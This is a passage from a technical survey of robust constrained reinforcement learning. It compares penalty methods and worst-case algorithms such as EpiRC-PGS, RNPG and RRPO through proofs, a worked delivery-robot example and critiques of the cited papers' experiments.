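Suppose that robust rewards lie between 0 and $R$, that some feasible policy has robust reward $V^\star$, and that the oracle returns a policy $\hat\pi$ whose score is within $\varepsilon_0$ of the highest. Then

$$V_r(\hat\pi)\ge V^\star-\varepsilon_0,\qquad [\,b-V_u(\hat\pi)\,]_+\le\frac{R-V^\star+\varepsilon_0}{\lambda}.$$

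The proof takes three steps:

1. The feasible policy pays no penalty, so it scores $V^\star$. The oracle's policy therefore has $F(\hat\pi)\ge V^\star-\varepsilon_0$.
2. A penalty can only lower a score, so $V_r(\hat\pi)\ge F(\hat\pi)$. This gives the bound on reward.
3. The penalty that $\hat\pi$ pays is $V_r(\hat\pi)-F(\hat\pi)$, which is at most $R-V^\star+\varepsilon_0$. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives the bound on the violation.

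Nothing here depends on Slater's condition, strong duality or the shape of the uncertainty set. The policy class can be any class that contains a feasible policy, and $V^\star$ can be the value of the best feasible policy in it.

In the delivery example $R=8$ and $V^\star=5$. With an oracle error of 0.1, a weight of $\lambda=31$ keeps the violation below 0.1. The example needs a much smaller weight, since an oracle with that error returns B once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.04. But the bound cannot be improved in general, because at $\lambda=1$ an exact oracle may return A, which ties with B, and A's violation of 3 equals the bound.

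Long tasks need a large penalty weight $\lambda$. With a reward of up to 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, the total discounted reward can reach 100. A designer who knows nothing about $V^\star$ has to assume it is 0, and then needs $\lambda=1{,}000$ to keep the violation below 0.1, even with an exact oracle.

The proof extends to several constraints. In Ma and colleagues' general problem, each safety score has its own threshold and its own worst model. If $F$ subtracts $\lambda$ times the sum of the violations, the same bound holds for the sum and therefore for each violation. The designer should first put the scores on comparable scales, because a single $\lambda$ would otherwise penalise one collision as much as one second of delay.

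For a quadratic penalty, the same steps show that the violation is at most $\sqrt{(R-V^\star+\varepsilon_0)/\beta}$. With $R-V^\star=3$ and an exact oracle, limiting the violation to 0.01 requires a weight of 300 for the rectified penalty or 30,000 for the quadratic penalty.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a guarantee of this kind to limit harmful answers from language models.

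### One adversary or two

Papers write the robust version of the penalty in two ways that look almost identical:

$$F(\pi)=\min_{P}V_{r,P}(\pi)-\lambda\Big[b-\min_{P}V_{u,P}(\pi)\Big]_+,$$

$$G(\pi)=\min_{P}\Big\{V_{r,P}(\pi)-\lambda\big[b-V_{u,P}(\pi)\big]_+\Big\}.$$

In $F$, separate adversaries choose the worst model for reward and the worst model for safety. In $G$, one adversary chooses a single model that minimises the whole expression. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) states its problem with separate worst cases but maximises an objective with one adversary.

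The two objectives are equal for every feasible policy. If the worst-case safety is at least $b$, safety is at least $b$ under every model, so all the penalties are zero and both objectives equal $V_r(\pi)$.

For other policies, $G$ is at least $F$. Under any single model, the reward is at least its worst-case value and the violation is at most its worst-case value. The expression inside the braces is therefore at least $F(\pi)$ for every model, so its minimum over models is also at least $F(\pi)$.

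The guarantee also holds for an oracle that maximises $G$, provided that $R$ bounds the reward under every model and not just the worst-case reward. As before, $G(\hat\pi)\ge V^\star-\varepsilon_0$. The adversary could choose the worst model for reward, so $G(\hat\pi)\le V_r(\hat\pi)$, which gives the bound on reward. It could also choose the worst model for safety, so

$$G(\hat\pi)\le R-\lambda\,[\,b-V_u(\hat\pi)\,]_+,$$

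which gives the bound on the violation.

But at the same weight, the two objectives can select different policies. Policy A earns 8 on crowded streets with no violation, and 10 on empty streets with a violation of 3. With separate adversaries, its score is $8-3\lambda$. With a single adversary, its score is the smaller of 8 and $10-3\lambda$, because the violation occurs only on empty streets, where A also earns the higher reward.

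| Weight | A, separate adversaries | A, single adversary | B, either version | Selected by $F$ | Selected by $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0.8$ | 5.6 | 7.6 | 5 | A | A |
| $\lambda=1.5$ | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5 | B | A |
| $\lambda=2$ | 2 | 4 | 5 | B | B |

The objective with separate adversaries selects B once $\lambda$ exceeds 1, while the objective with a single adversary selects B only once $\lambda$ exceeds $5/3$. A designer who takes a value of $\lambda$ from a paper should therefore check which objective the paper uses.

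Scoring a policy costs about the same either way, because the single-adversary objective splits into two ordinary robust values:

$$G(\pi)=\min\Big\{V_r(\pi),\;\min_P V_{r+\lambda u,P}(\pi)-\lambda b\Big\}.$$

A robust evaluation oracle can compute $G$ with one call for the reward $r$ and one for the combined reward $r+\lambda u$. Computing $F$ needs one call for $r$ and one for $u$.

### When a finite weight is enough

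The general bound never reaches zero, but a finite weight often removes the violation completely. Let $V^\star$ now be the value of the best feasible policy. An infeasible policy scores less than $V^\star$ when its penalty exceeds the extra reward it earns. Every maximiser of $F$ is therefore feasible if $\lambda$ is greater than

$$\lambda_0=\sup_{\pi:\,V_u(\pi)<b}\frac{V_r(\pi)-V^\star}{b-V_u(\pi)},$$

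the highest price, in reward per unit of safety, that any violation can fetch. In the delivery example A is the only infeasible policy, and $\lambda_0=(8-5)/3=1$.

When $\lambda>\lambda_0$, the guarantee for an inexact oracle also improves. A policy that violates the constraint by $v$ scores at most $V^\star-(\lambda-\lambda_0)v$, so the oracle's policy violates it by at most $\varepsilon_0/(\lambda-\lambda_0)$. With the weight fixed, this bound shrinks as the oracle's error does.

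If strong duality holds, $\lambda_0$ is at most $\lambda^\star$, the multiplier that solves the dual. If some policy also exceeds the threshold by a margin $\zeta$, then $\lambda^\star$ is at most $R/\zeta$. Without strong duality, the Lagrange multiplier at the solution can be too small a weight to enforce the constraint. In the cosine example this multiplier is 0.58, but a rectified weight of 1 still selects $x=\pi/2$, which violates the constraint, and only weights above 1.73 select a point that satisfies it.

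A finite $\lambda_0$ can exist without strong duality. In Ma and colleagues' two-state problem with $b=0.1$, the best feasible policy maximises the objective with the rectified penalty at every weight above 2.73, but no weight makes it optimal with the signed penalty. At weights between 2.73 and 3, however, "always stay" is still a local maximum, so gradient ascent that starts there never reaches the best feasible policy.

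A finite policy class always has a finite $\lambda_0$, since only finitely many policies can violate the constraint. In a continuous class $\lambda_0$ can be infinite. For example, a robot has one adjustable setting, the probability $x$ of hurrying on each of the two legs of its route. Hurrying raises the total reward by $x$, but it is dangerous only if the robot hurries on both legs, so safety falls by $x^2$. If the threshold equals the safety of never hurrying, the penalised value is $V^\star+x-\lambda x^2$, which is highest at $x=1/(2\lambda)$. The robot violates the constraint at every finite weight, because a small $x$ reduces safety much less than it raises reward. No policy in this example is strictly feasible.

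A quadratic penalty has this defect even in simple problems. Suppose the delivery robot chooses A with probability $p$ before the run, and B otherwise. The robust reward is then $5+3p$ and the violation is $3p$. The best choice is $p=0$ with a rectified weight above 1, but $p=1/(6\beta)$ with a quadratic penalty, which is never zero. At $\beta=5$, the robot takes the unsafe route in 3% of runs.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, compare the weights for a class of problems in which strong duality holds. If $\nu^\star$ is the best multiplier and $\epsilon$ the tolerance for both reward and violation, a rectified weight of $2\nu^\star+2$ is enough, whereas their quadratic weight is

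$$\frac{(\nu^\star+1)\big(\nu^\star+\sqrt{\nu^{\star2}+2}\big)}{\epsilon}.$$

For $\nu^\star=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the weights are 4 and 546. When the objective has kinks, as worst-case values often do, the bound on gradient evaluations grows as $\epsilon^{-3}$ with the rectified penalty and $\epsilon^{-6}$ with the quadratic penalty. The quadratic penalty is better suited to smooth problems, where it keeps the objective smooth and the bound grows only as $\epsilon^{-2}$.

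### Tightening the threshold

A designer who doesn't know $\lambda_0$ can aim for a slightly higher threshold, $b+\tau$. If some policy reaches it with robust reward $V^\star_\tau$, the basic guarantee ensures that the returned policy meets the original threshold whenever

$$\lambda\ge\frac{R-V^\star_\tau+\varepsilon_0}{\tau}.$$

The drawback is that the reward guarantee now refers to $V^\star_\tau$, which is C's reward of 3 in the delivery example with $\tau=0.1$. With an exact oracle, the condition requires a weight of 50, and the oracle returns C at that weight.

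A moderate weight does better here. At $\lambda=10$, B falls short of 6.1 by 0.1 and loses only 1 point, so it scores 4 against C's 3. The oracle returns B, which meets the original threshold and earns 5. The guaranteed safety at this weight is only 5.6, so the designer has to evaluate B to confirm that it is safe.

Tightening lowers robust reward less when the class contains policies between B and C. If the robot may choose randomly between B and C before each run, choosing C in one run out of 30 brings expected robust safety to 6.1 and lowers robust reward by 0.07.

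### The price of a large weight

With an exact oracle, a designer could simply choose a very large $\lambda$. But practical oracles use estimated gradients to maximise $F$, and a large $\lambda$ makes this harder.

The slope of $F$ changes abruptly at the safety threshold. Suppose a setting $x$ adds $x$ to the reward and makes the safety $b-x$. The best value is then $x=0$. Gradient ascent raises $x$ by the step size when $x$ is at or below 0, and lowers it by $\lambda-1$ times the step size when $x$ is above 0. With a step size of 0.01 and $\lambda=2$, $x$ oscillates within 0.01 of the optimum. With the same step size and $\lambda=30$, each small violation lowers $x$ by 0.29, which takes 29 steps to recover. On average $x$ is −0.14, so the robot gives up reward for safety that the constraint does not require. Smaller steps reduce the lost reward but take longer.

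A large weight also amplifies noise. If the estimated gradient of $V_u$ has standard error $\sigma$, the penalty adds error $\lambda\sigma$ whenever it is active. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 30 without increasing this error takes 900 times as many sample runs.

Noise can change which policy looks best. B meets its threshold exactly, so about half of the noisy estimates of its safety fall below 6 and incur a penalty, while estimates above 6 receive no bonus. If the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, B's average penalty is about $0.04\lambda$. At weights above 50, this penalty exceeds B's 2-point lead over C, so an oracle that averages noisy scores selects C. That choice is too cautious, since the exact objective would still select B.

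*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* gives a bound on how the total number of sample runs grows with the penalty weight. For a quadratic weight $\beta$ and a fixed accuracy, the number of runs per update grows as $\beta^2$ and the number of updates as $\beta$, so a weight ten times as large can require up to 1,000 times as many runs in total. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced P3O, an algorithm that adds the rectified penalty to PPO. It also shows that the weight has to stay finite, because otherwise the error of the approximate objective that P3O optimises is uncontrolled.

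### The 2026 evidence for and against penalties

Wolf and colleagues provide evidence in favour of penalties. Their agent must explore by visiting states and actions as evenly as possible while respecting a safety limit. They compare a quadratic penalty with a fixed weight to a tuned primal-dual method. One task is a frozen-lake grid, and the other is to swing up a pole on a cart that must stay within a narrow range. The table gives the share of policies saved late in training that were within each tolerance of the limit.

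| Task | Method | Violation at most 0.1 | Violation at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Penalty | 97% | 92% |
| Grid | Primal-dual | 65% | 51% |
| Cart and pole | Penalty | 97% | 94% |
| Cart and pole | Primal-dual | 70% | 53% |

The penalty method achieved this safety without weakening performance. On the cart task, 86% of its late policies held the pole up for more than 60 steps, compared with 42% for the primal-dual method. The multiplier kept the primal-dual policies oscillating around the limit.

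The weight was also easy to choose. Once it was large enough for feasibility, increasing it further mainly slowed training and left the quality of exploration almost unchanged. On the grid, raising $\beta$ from 0.005 to 100, a factor of 20,000, increased the number of training epochs from about 2,200 to 10,000. This slowdown was much smaller than the theory allows. A signed weight is harder to tune because it can be wrong in both directions. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, finding a weight that removed half of a neural network's parameters took seven training runs.

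In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) argue that penalties need careful tuning and that large weights make policies too cautious. Their algorithm keeps the signed multiplier and adds a quadratic penalty that is active only during a violation. This penalty divides the squared violation by the squared length of the constraint's gradient, which approximates the squared distance to the safe region in parameter space. The correction is therefore stronger where the constraint changes more slowly with the parameters.

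Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on five walking or swimming robots and four navigation tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. CSPO's average cost was below the limit on all nine. EPO, a penalty method that raises its weight during training, stayed below the limit on eight but earned less reward than CSPO on eight of the nine. EPO's cost on the five robots was only 11 to 19, which fits the criticism of over-caution, but CSPO's cost was only 5 and 7 on two of them. On the hopping robot, CSPO earned more reward than P3O (1,692 against 1,255) at a lower cost (7.1 against 24.4).

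Part of CSPO's advantage may come from tuning. Its correction strength had one value for the robots and another for navigation, while P3O used a weight of 20 throughout. On the simulated cheetah, another algorithm, FOCOPS, earned 43% more reward than CSPO while staying within the limit.

The same experiments contain evidence that adding a penalty to a multiplier helps. After a violation, CSPO returned to safety faster than PPO with a multiplier alone on all nine tasks, and APPO, which combines a multiplier with an ordinary quadratic penalty, did so on eight. Both research groups thus found that a multiplier alone corrects violations too slowly, but they disagree about whether to keep the multiplier.

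The delivery example shows why the combination can work. With a signed weight of 0.5 and a quadratic weight of 0.5, A scores 2, B scores 5 and C scores 4.5. The penalty rules out A, so the multiplier can stay small enough for B to score higher than C. B meets the threshold exactly, so the multiplier then stops changing.

None of these experiments used an uncertainty set. Wolf and colleagues' theory relies on the problem becoming convex in the occupancy measure, and worst-case models remove that convexity. Their results show that gradient methods can optimise a penalised objective when one model is known, but are much weaker evidence that the same methods can maximise $F$.

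### An answer even when no policy is safe

An oracle for $F$ always returns a policy, even when no feasible one exists. Suppose the delivery company raises the safety threshold to 10, which none of the three policies can reach. At $\lambda=2$ the scores are −6 for A, −3 for B and 1 for C. The oracle returns C, whose safety is 9, and the company cannot tell from this output that the task was impossible. At $\lambda=0.5$ the oracle returns A, which misses the threshold by 7.

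If rewards are never negative, a feasible policy scores at least 0, so a returned score below $-\varepsilon_0$ proves that no feasible policy exists. At $\lambda=4$, an exact oracle returns C with a score of −1, which proves that no policy meets the threshold. This test requires a known bound on the oracle's error, because without one a low score may only mean that the oracle failed to find a better policy.

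One call to a robust evaluation oracle with error $\varepsilon$ certifies the returned policy if the estimated safety is at least $b+\varepsilon$. If the policy fails this check, the designer can double $\lambda$ and search again. Starting from $\lambda=1$, seven doublings are enough to exceed a $\lambda_0$ of 100. If the check keeps failing, $\lambda$ may still be too small, the oracle may be inaccurate, or the problem may have no solution.

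A certificate also holds only within the uncertainty set. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) points out that a penalty in training, whether fixed or learned, does not guarantee that a robot's policy will respect the constraint, especially in situations unlike its training. The paper therefore uses the learned policy and value function inside a planner that enforces the constraint explicitly as the robot moves. Its analysis shows that this is possible if the penalty is large enough and a feasible policy exists, because each action of the optimal policy then has a nearby action that satisfies the constraint and still makes progress on the task.

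## Algorithms that query only the worst-case value of a policy

An oracle that maximises the penalised robust value would solve the robust constrained problem, and Arnob Ghosh's 2024 method assumes one. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues object that this maximisation is the hard part. A robust evaluation oracle is a weaker assumption, because for common uncertainty sets it can be implemented in a few lines of code. Several recent algorithms therefore compute the worst-case reward and safety of the current policy, along with their gradients, and use these to choose the next policy.

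### Computing a worst-case value

For an sa-rectangular set, the evaluator has to find the worst next-state distribution for each state and action. A popular choice of set contains every distribution $p$ whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the nominal $p_0$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{p_0(s')},$$

is at most a radius $\kappa$. The search over distributions then reduces to a search over one number $\theta$:

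$$\min_{p:\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|p_0)\le\kappa}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\;=\;\max_{\theta>0}\Big[-\theta\kappa-\theta\ln\sum_{s'}p_0(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\theta}\Big].$$

The worst distribution is proportional to $p_0(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\theta}$ at the best $\theta$, so it shifts probability towards states with low value.

Suppose a robot's next street is clear with probability 0.9, with a future reward of 10, and blocked with probability 0.1, with a future reward of 0. The nominal average is 9. With $\kappa=0.0444$, the bracket equals 7.31 at $\theta=5$, 8.00 at $\theta=12.3$ and 7.50 at $\theta=30$. The maximum is 8, and the worst distribution doubles the chance of a blocked street to 0.2. (The version of this formula in the appendix of Ganguly and colleagues lacks a minus sign and would give −8.)

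The complete oracle has four steps:

1. Solve the robust recursion for the current policy by repeated passes.
2. Read off the worst distribution for every state and action. Together these form the worst model.
3. Compute the policy's action values $Q(s,a)$ and its visiting frequencies $d(s)$ under that model by solving linear equations.
4. Return the robust value and its gradient, which for each action probability is $d(s)\,Q(s,a)/(1-\gamma)$.

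Each pass through the recursion shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$. If rewards are at most 1 per step, reaching an error of 0.01 takes up to 66 passes at $\gamma=0.9$ and 917 at $\gamma=0.99$.

Searching for $\theta$ for every state and action in every pass is slow, so both research groups keep $\theta$ fixed in their experiments. This replaces the hard limit on divergence with a penalty of $\theta$ per unit of divergence. Kitamura and colleagues cite a proof that fixing $\theta$ matches the exact calculation for some radius, but that radius can vary widely, as the street example shows. At $\theta=2$, the chance of a blocked street rises to 94%, which corresponds to a radius of about 2. If a clear street were worth only 1, the same $\theta$ would raise the chance to 15%, which corresponds to a radius of 0.015. Reward and safety usually have different spreads, so a fixed $\theta$ can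 test them against uncertainty sets of different sizes.

The pseudocode of Ganguly and colleagues uses the radius itself as $\theta$. In one task the radius is 0.1, so a next state that is worse by 1 gets about 22,000 times its nominal weight. If their code follows the pseudocode, the adversary nearly always picks the worst state the robot could reach.

Other uncertainty sets need different formulas. For problems too large to store values in a table, some evaluators approximate the value by a weighted sum of features and use a set for which taking the worst case means subtracting a multiple of the length of the weight vector. These evaluators need samples only from the nominal model.

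### EpiRC-PGS: bisecting on a reward threshold

EpiRC-PGS, the algorithm of Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, turns the reward into a second constraint. It guesses a reward level $y$ and asks whether any policy achieves both $V_r(\pi)\ge y$ and $V_u(\pi)\ge b$. The larger of the two shortfalls is

$$\Delta_y(\pi)=\max\{\,y-V_r(\pi),\;b-V_u(\pi)\,\}.$$

The level $y$ is achievable exactly when some policy has a shortfall of at most 0. Raising $y$ never reduces the smallest shortfall, so the algorithm can find the highest achievable level by repeatedly halving the search range. The method is named after this reformulation, which optimisation textbooks call the epigraph form.

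For the delivery robot, with possible rewards from 0 to 8, the search starts like this:

| Range for $y$ | Test | Shortfall of A | Shortfall of B | Shortfall of C | Achievable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 to 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 4 to 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 to 6 | 5.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | No |

The range closes in on 5, and B is the policy that achieves it. After ten tests the range is less than 0.01 wide.

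Each test requires the smallest shortfall over the whole policy class, which is another optimisation problem. EpiRC-PGS tackles it with projected gradient steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy's robust reward and robust safety.
2. Select whichever of the two has the larger shortfall.
3. Move the action probabilities a small step $\alpha$ along the gradient of that one value.
4. Replace the result with the nearest valid set of probabilities.
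5. After $T$ steps, return the policy with the smallest shortfall found so far.

Because each step uses a single gradient, reward and safety gradients cannot cancel as they can in the Lagrangian. The original claim was that $T$ of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ is enough for each test, with about $\log_2\big(2/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\big)$ tests in total, provided that runs can start in every state and the errors in the evaluator and its gradients are of order $\varepsilon^2$. This claim, since withdrawn, relied on the shortfall having no bad local minima, which is false in general. The outer search is still correct if an exact oracle solves the inner problem.

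The claimed bound was already too large to be practical. For a finite list of models with $S$ states and $A$ actions, it grows as $S^5A^4(1-\gamma)^{-14}$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by $10^{14}$.

The method did much better in experiments. Kitamura and colleagues used the same random problems as for the Lagrangian method, with five to seven states. They ran 1,000 or 10,000 gradient steps per test and started each test from the previous policy. EpiRC-PGS quickly found feasible, low-cost policies in every setting, including the two where versions of the Lagrangian method failed. With a single known model, it came close to the optimum computed by linear programming. The robust settings had no such benchmark, so those results show feasibility and an advantage over the Lagrangian method, but not that the policies were nearly optimal.

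### What noise does to the bisection

Bisection is fragile because it never returns to a range it has rejected. In the delivery example, B meets the safety threshold exactly, so its shortfall at $y=4$ is 0. If the evaluator underestimates B's safety by 0.1 and is otherwise exact, B's measured shortfall is 0.1, and the algorithm rejects $y=4$ and everything above it, including the correct answer of 5. The search ends at 3 and returns C, with 2 less reward than B. If the error is equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens in half of all runs.

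A theorem of Kitamura and colleagues says that bisection cannot lose this much. If the evaluator's error is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$, the inner search comes within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the smallest shortfall and there are $K$ tests, the theorem bounds both the lost reward and the violation by

$$2(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})+\frac{2^{-K}}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the delivery example this would be about 0.2. The theorem concerns the class of all stationary policies, but it fails for that class too. Suppose every action is equally safe and every policy meets the threshold exactly. An evaluator that slightly underestimates safety then rejects every reward level, and the search ends at $y=0$, where even the worst policy passes.

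The bound holds again if the algorithm accepts a level when the measured shortfall is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$, instead of at most 0. It then never rejects an achievable level, and any policy that passes has a true shortfall of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+2\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$. With a tolerance of 0.1, the search in the delivery example returns B.

Bisection can deal with random noise if each test averages many evaluations and allows a tolerance. Ganguly and colleagues argue that bisection works only with perfect estimates, which is true of the strict test. If one evaluation has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.01, and a test with a tolerance of 0.03 would wrongly reject an achievable level about one time in 700. Each test then needs 100 times as many evaluations.

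### RNPG: working on the larger term

Ganguly and colleagues remove the outer search. Their algorithm, robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), minimises a single objective, which is easiest to write with a cost in place of the reward. Let $J_0(\pi)$ be the robust cost of a policy and $J_1(\pi)-b$ the amount by which a second robust cost exceeds its limit. RNPG minimises

$$\Phi(\pi)=\max\left\{\frac{J_0(\pi)}{\lambda},\;J_1(\pi)-b\right\}.$$

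For a large $\lambda$, the first term is small, so any substantial violation determines the maximum.

To apply this to the delivery robot, let the cost be 10 minus the reward. The robust costs are 2 for A, 5 for B and 7 for C. The constraint terms are the earlier safety shortfalls, which are 3 for A, 0 for B and −3 for C.

| $\lambda$ | $\Phi(A)$ | $\Phi(B)$ | $\Phi(C)$ | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
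| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | B |
| 50 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.14 | B |

B scores $5/\lambda$, which is always less than C's $7/\lambda$ and is less than A's 3 once $\lambda$ exceeds $5/3$.

When the robot could choose A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, a rectified penalty with a weight above 1 removed the violation, but RNPG's objective leaves a small violation at every finite $\lambda$. The cost is $5-3p$ and the violation is $3p$, so the objective is smallest when $(5-3p)/\lambda=3p$. At $\lambda=50$, the robot takes the unsafe route in 3.3% of runs and misses the threshold by 0.098. Ganguly and colleagues prove that $\lambda=2/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ keeps the violation below $\varepsilon$ if costs are at most 1 per step.

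A large $\lambda$ also makes RNPG sensitive to noise. At $\lambda=50$ the scores of B and C differ by only 0.04. If the evaluator underestimates B's safety by 0.15, B's score rises to 0.15 and RNPG chooses C. Bisection makes the same mistake here, for a similar reason.

The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all actions and repeats three steps:

1. Call the robust evaluator for the objective and for each constraint.
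2. Select the term $i$ that is currently the largest.
3. In every state, update the action probabilities by mirror descent, with the factor $\exp(-\alpha Q_i(s,a))$ for each action. Here $Q_i$ is the action's total cost for the selected term under that term's worst model, divided by $\lambda$ if the term is the objective.

At the end, it returns the policy with the lowest $\Phi$ among those it visited. Ganguly and colleagues also tested RPPG, a version that uses the same objective with projected gradient steps like those of EpiRC-PGS.

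### The assumptions behind RNPG's rate

To guarantee a feasible policy, Ganguly and colleagues first tighten every constraint by a margin $\xi$, replacing $J_n-b_n$ with $J_n-b_n+\xi$. The theorem then makes three assumptions, besides an accurate evaluator:

1. The optimal policy $\pi^\star$ satisfies every constraint with a known margin: $\max_n\,[J_n(\pi^\star)-b_n]\le-\xi$ for some $\xi>0$.
2. There is a $\beta\in(0,1)$ such that $\gamma\,p(s'\mid s,a)\le\beta\,p_0(s'\mid s,a)$ for every model $p$ in the set and all $s$, $a$ and $s'$.
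3. One policy minimises $\max\{V_0(s)/\lambda,\;\max_n[V_n(s)-b_n]\}$ from every state $s$ at once, where $V_n(s)$ is the robust total cost $n$ for a run that starts in $s$.

Under these assumptions, RNPG finds a feasible policy whose cost is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after a number of iterations of order

$$\frac{S\,\log A}{\varepsilon^2\,\xi^2\,(1-\gamma)^2\,(1-\beta)^2}.$$

The proof actually gives $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, because the required $\lambda$ also grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

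The first assumption is stronger than Slater's condition because it requires the best policy, not just some policy, to satisfy the constraint with a margin. The best policy in the delivery example, B, has no margin because it meets the threshold exactly, which is typical when safety and reward conflict.

The inequality in the second assumption is much stricter than the requirement Ganguly and colleagues describe, which is that the nominal model give positive probability to everything that can happen. Since the nominal model is in the set, $\beta$ must be at least $\gamma$, and no transition can become more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as in the nominal model. At $\gamma=0.99$, a 10% chance of a blocked street could rise to at most 10.1%. Doubling it, as in the KL example, would need $\gamma$ below 0.5. Small shifts can still add up over a long run, but the theorem excludes most of the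 model errors a robot's designer would worry about.

The third assumption holds for many robust problems without constraints, where one policy is often best from every state. A constraint usually breaks this property. Suppose a robot's first leg always uses half of its risk budget. The best policy for the whole journey can then use only the other half on the second leg, while the best policy for a run that starts at the second leg can use the full budget.

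Even these assumptions don't fully support the proof. One step requires that, from every later state, the minimising policy has a lower cost than the current policy in the term that RNPG has selected. The third assumption covers only the larger of the two terms. For example, if from some state the current policy has an objective term of 3 and a constraint term of 1, and the minimising policy has 2 for both, the minimising policy has the lower maximum but the higher constraint cost.

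A second theorem drops the first of the three assumptions and sets $\xi=0$ and $\lambda=2/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$. The returned policy may then violate the constraints by up to $\varepsilon$, and the iteration count grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, the rate originally claimed for each EpiRC-PGS test.

### RNPG in experiments

Ganguly and colleagues compared the two methods on four small problems. In river-swim, a swimmer finds the largest reward at the dangerous end of a row of six islands. Another problem is a random MDP with 15 states and 20 actions, and the other two are $4\times4$ grids with hazards. RNPG used $\lambda=50$ and $\gamma=0.99$ throughout. The table gives running times in seconds on an ordinary processor.

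| Task | RNPG | EpiRC-PGS, $\gamma=0.9$ | EpiRC-PGS, $\gamma=0.99$ | EpiRC-PGS, $\gamma=0.995$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River-swim | 48.6 | 190.5 | 228.7 | 290.2 |
| Random MDP | 78.4 | 290.2 | 316.2 | 453.1 |
| Frozen lake | 160.3 | 453.7 | 561.5 | 620.1 |
| Garbage collection | 177.1 | 344.9 | 400.1 | 489.5 |

At the same discount factor of 0.99, RNPG was 2.3 to 4.7 times as fast. Both methods made 1,000 policy updates, so the comparison measures time per update and does not test the claimed improvement in the iteration bound from $\varepsilon^{-4}$ to $\varepsilon^{-2}$. For river-swim at $\gamma=0.9$, with $\varepsilon=\xi=0.1$, RNPG's stated bound is over 400 million iterations even without its constant factor.

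The next table compares the best policies from each method at $\gamma=0.99$.

| Task | Constraint | RNPG reward | RNPG constraint value | EpiRC-PGS reward | EpiRC-PGS constraint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River-swim | at most 42.5 | 102.1 | 42.2 | 121.2 | 48.1 |
| Random MDP | at least 90 | 208.1 | 98.7 | 100.6 | 108.3 |
| Frozen lake | at most 52.5 | 109.2 | 39.2 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Garbage collection | at most 52.5 | 172.2 | 22.1 | 142.5 | 55.6 |

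RNPG met all four constraints, and EpiRC-PGS met one. On the last three tasks RNPG also earned more reward, about twice as much on the random MDP. However, EpiRC-PGS's inner searches may have stopped too early, because it had only 100 gradient steps for each of its ten tests. Its designers had used at least 1,000 steps on smaller problems.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Its list of settings gives the river-swim limit as 42, which RNPG's policy would violate, and the garbage-collection limit as 60, which EpiRC-PGS's policy would meet. On the three tasks other than the random MDP, rewards are at most 1 per step, so the discounted total cannot exceed 100 at $\gamma=0.99$, yet RNPG's reported totals are all above 100. The reported rewards are probably best read as relative scores.

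RPPG helps separate the effect of the new objective from that of the new update. It took the same kind of gradient step as EpiRC-PGS but without the bisection, and its running time was close to RNPG's on most tasks. Its policies received less reward than RNPG's on three tasks and slightly exceeded the limit on two. The simpler objective therefore seems to account for most of the speedup, while the mirror-descent update improved the policies.

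The claim about noise rests mainly on a neural-network version of the method, tested on balancing a pole on a cart with a cost limit of 200. Under disturbances absent from training, RNPG's version achieved a reward of 495 with a cost of 198, and a non-robust method achieved the same reward with a cost of 295. EpiRC-PGS achieved a reward of only 115 and took 24,029 seconds to train, against 7,175 for RNPG's version, which Ganguly and colleagues blame on the bisection. EpiRC-PGS had a cost of 54, well within the limit, but could not keep the pole up for a full episode. One task is not enough to tell whether noise, too little training or the adaptation to neural networks caused the failure.

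### RRPO: repairing constraints first

As $\lambda$ grows, RNPG comes close to a simple rule: repair the constraint whenever the policy violates it, and otherwise improve the reward. An earlier algorithm called CRPO applies this rule without an uncertainty set. RRPO, the algorithm of Ma and colleagues, adapts it to worst-case values and keeps a record $d_0$ of the reward of an earlier acceptable policy. After evaluating the current policy, it does one of three things:

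- If safety is more than a tolerance $\delta$ below the threshold, it takes a step to raise robust safety.
- If safety is acceptable but the reward is below $d_0-\delta$, it takes a step to raise robust reward.
- If both are acceptable, it saves the policy and sets $d_0$ to its reward.

Each step is a mirror-descent update with the factor $\exp\big(\eta\,Q_i(s,a)/(1-\gamma)\big)$, where $Q_i$ is the robust action value for reward or safety and $\eta$ is the step size.

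As printed, the third case leaves the policy unchanged. With an exact evaluator, the same policy would be acceptable again at every later iteration, so the algorithm would never update it. The algorithm needs a reward step in this case too, as in CRPO.

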